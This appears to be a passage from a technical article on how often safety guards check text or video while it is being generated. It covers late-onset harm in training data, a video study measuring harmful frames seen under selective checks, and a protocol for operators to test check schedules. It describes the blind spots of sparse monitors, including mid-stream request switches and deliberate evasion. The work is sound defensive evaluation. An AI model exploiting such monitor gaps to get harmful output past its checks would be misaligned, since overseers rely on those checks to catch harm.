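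Current datasets contain few responses that turn unsafe late. In HaloGuard's first training set, only 2.2% of 144,721 unsafe responses had any safe text before the harm. A guard trained on such data can learn to classify the prompt and ignore the response. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and the first version of HaloGuard classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

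If a guard flags a dangerous prompt at the first token and keeps flagging it, a check at token 200 gives the same verdict as a check at token 2. Almost any schedule would therefore look good with this guard on an ordinary benchmark. The test would show no misses at a low check rate, but it would not measure whether the schedule catches harm that starts partway through a harmless-looking answer. Lenin and colleagues built a second training set in which 51.2% of unsafe responses begin with safe text, and a test of schedules needs similar material.

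### The closest measurement comes from video

Cao and colleagues studied a model that generates video in chunks and shows each chunk immediately. They measured exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the guard stops the video. A small classifier reads the generator's internal states at every chunk and determines when to run a slower but more accurate video model. The table shows average exposure on unsafe requests.

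| Chunks checked by the video model | Exposure in 81-frame videos | Exposure in 249-frame videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 134.01 |
| Random | 37.20 | 116.49 |
| Selected by the classifier | 2.35 | 8.78 |
| All | 0.91 | 2.09 |

For harmless short videos, the selective schedule sent an average of 5.3 frames to the video model, while checking every chunk sent 80.1. Average exposure rose only slightly under the selective schedule, but the share of unsafe requests for which the viewer saw at least one harmful frame rose from 10.4% to 19.0%. In the longer videos, it rose from 17.4% to 38.2%. An operator who looked only at average exposure would miss this increase.

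The comparison with random checks probably overstates the benefit of choosing when to check. Cao and colleagues matched the two schedules by the computation they used on harmless videos. Random checks are spread equally across all videos, while the classifier sent an average of 21.7 frames per unsafe request to the video model. Part of the gain therefore comes from identifying which videos need checks, as in the mathematical tests of learned triggers.

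The selective schedule did much worse when the researchers replaced a harmless request with an unsafe one after the video had started. Average exposure was 10.93 frames without checks, 6.63 with selected checks and 1.48 with checks on every chunk. They explain that the generator's stored states still reflected the harmless opening, so the picture changed before the signal that controls the gate did. A gate that uses a language model's internal states could have the same weakness, but nobody seems to have tested this.

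Regular sampling can also limit exposure better than a learned gate on unfamiliar material. For requests that never name the harm, exposure was 2.08 with an image classifier that checked two frames per second, compared with 3.26 with the gate's selective schedule. But the classifier scored about twice as many frames of harmless video.

The video model that ran the checks also helped to label the harmful chunks, which favours the schedules that use it. The ranking was the same in 70 videos that people had labelled, with exposures of 39.1 for random checks, 3.1 for selected checks and 1.2 for checks on every chunk. These results are good evidence that a gate can skip most of the checks but do worse on late harm, though the exact rates don't carry over to text.

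### How to test a schedule

Because the published figures are so limited, operators have to measure misses on their own system. They can compare many schedules on one set of responses:

1. **Collect complete responses.** Use the product's base model and decoding settings, with all interventions switched off. Include safe responses, long responses and responses that turn harmful late.
2. **Label the responses and mark the onsets.** The labels should not come from the supervisor under test, or its own misses will count as safe. Zibakhsh and colleagues located onsets automatically for training but found none in 11.6% of unsafe responses. People should label such cases by hand, because leaving them out could remove the hardest ones.
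3. **Run dense checks in the background.** At every token, record the supervisor's score and any signal that the gate uses, such as entropy, without changing the text.
4. **Replay each schedule.** Keep only the scores at the positions that the schedule would check, and apply the alarm rule. Calibrate a separate threshold for each schedule on other safe responses, so that all schedules have the same false-alarm rate. For a fixed interval of 20 tokens, replay all 20 possible starting positions.
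5. **Report misses and delays by category.** Separate the types of harm, and early onsets from late ones. Count the misses that dense checks also make, then sort the additional ones into late detections, blind spots and closed gates. Give the longest delays as well as the average.

Lenin and colleagues generate the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, which is a convenient way to obtain late onsets at exactly known positions. These responses suit tests of fixed intervals. Testing an entropy gate also requires responses that the base model wrote itself, because the model's entropy may be different on other text.

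The recorded scores must match those the supervisor would compute under the sparse schedule. This is easy for a guard that reads the full text at each check. But a classifier whose memory updates only when it runs would produce different scores if it skipped tokens, so the operator has to rerun it for each schedule.

Replaying recorded text matches a live run only until the supervisor first intervenes. This is enough to test a guard that ends the response when it intervenes. If the supervisor instead replaces a token or rolls back, the base model would write a different continuation, and we can't tell from the recorded text whether that continuation would be safe. Replay can still narrow the choice to two or three schedules. The operator should then run these live and have an independent judge assess them.

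Ordinary test prompts can also make sparse checks look more effective than they are if some users deliberately try to evade them, so the operator should test for evasion separately.

The number of unsafe responses limits what the test can prove. If a schedule misses none of 300 unsafe responses, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no misses in 300 responses about 5% of the time:

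0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The operator would need about 3,000 unsafe responses without a miss to show, with the same 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Replaying each response with 20 different starting positions gives a more precise estimate for that response, but the replays are not independent, so 300 responses do not count as 6,000.

The limits are much wider for individual types of harm. If the 300 responses cover ten types equally, a schedule that misses none of the 30 responses of one type could still have a miss rate as high as 9.5% for that type. The Qwen Team's test set has only about 73 late onsets, so even a schedule that caught them all could have a miss rate as high as 4% on such responses.
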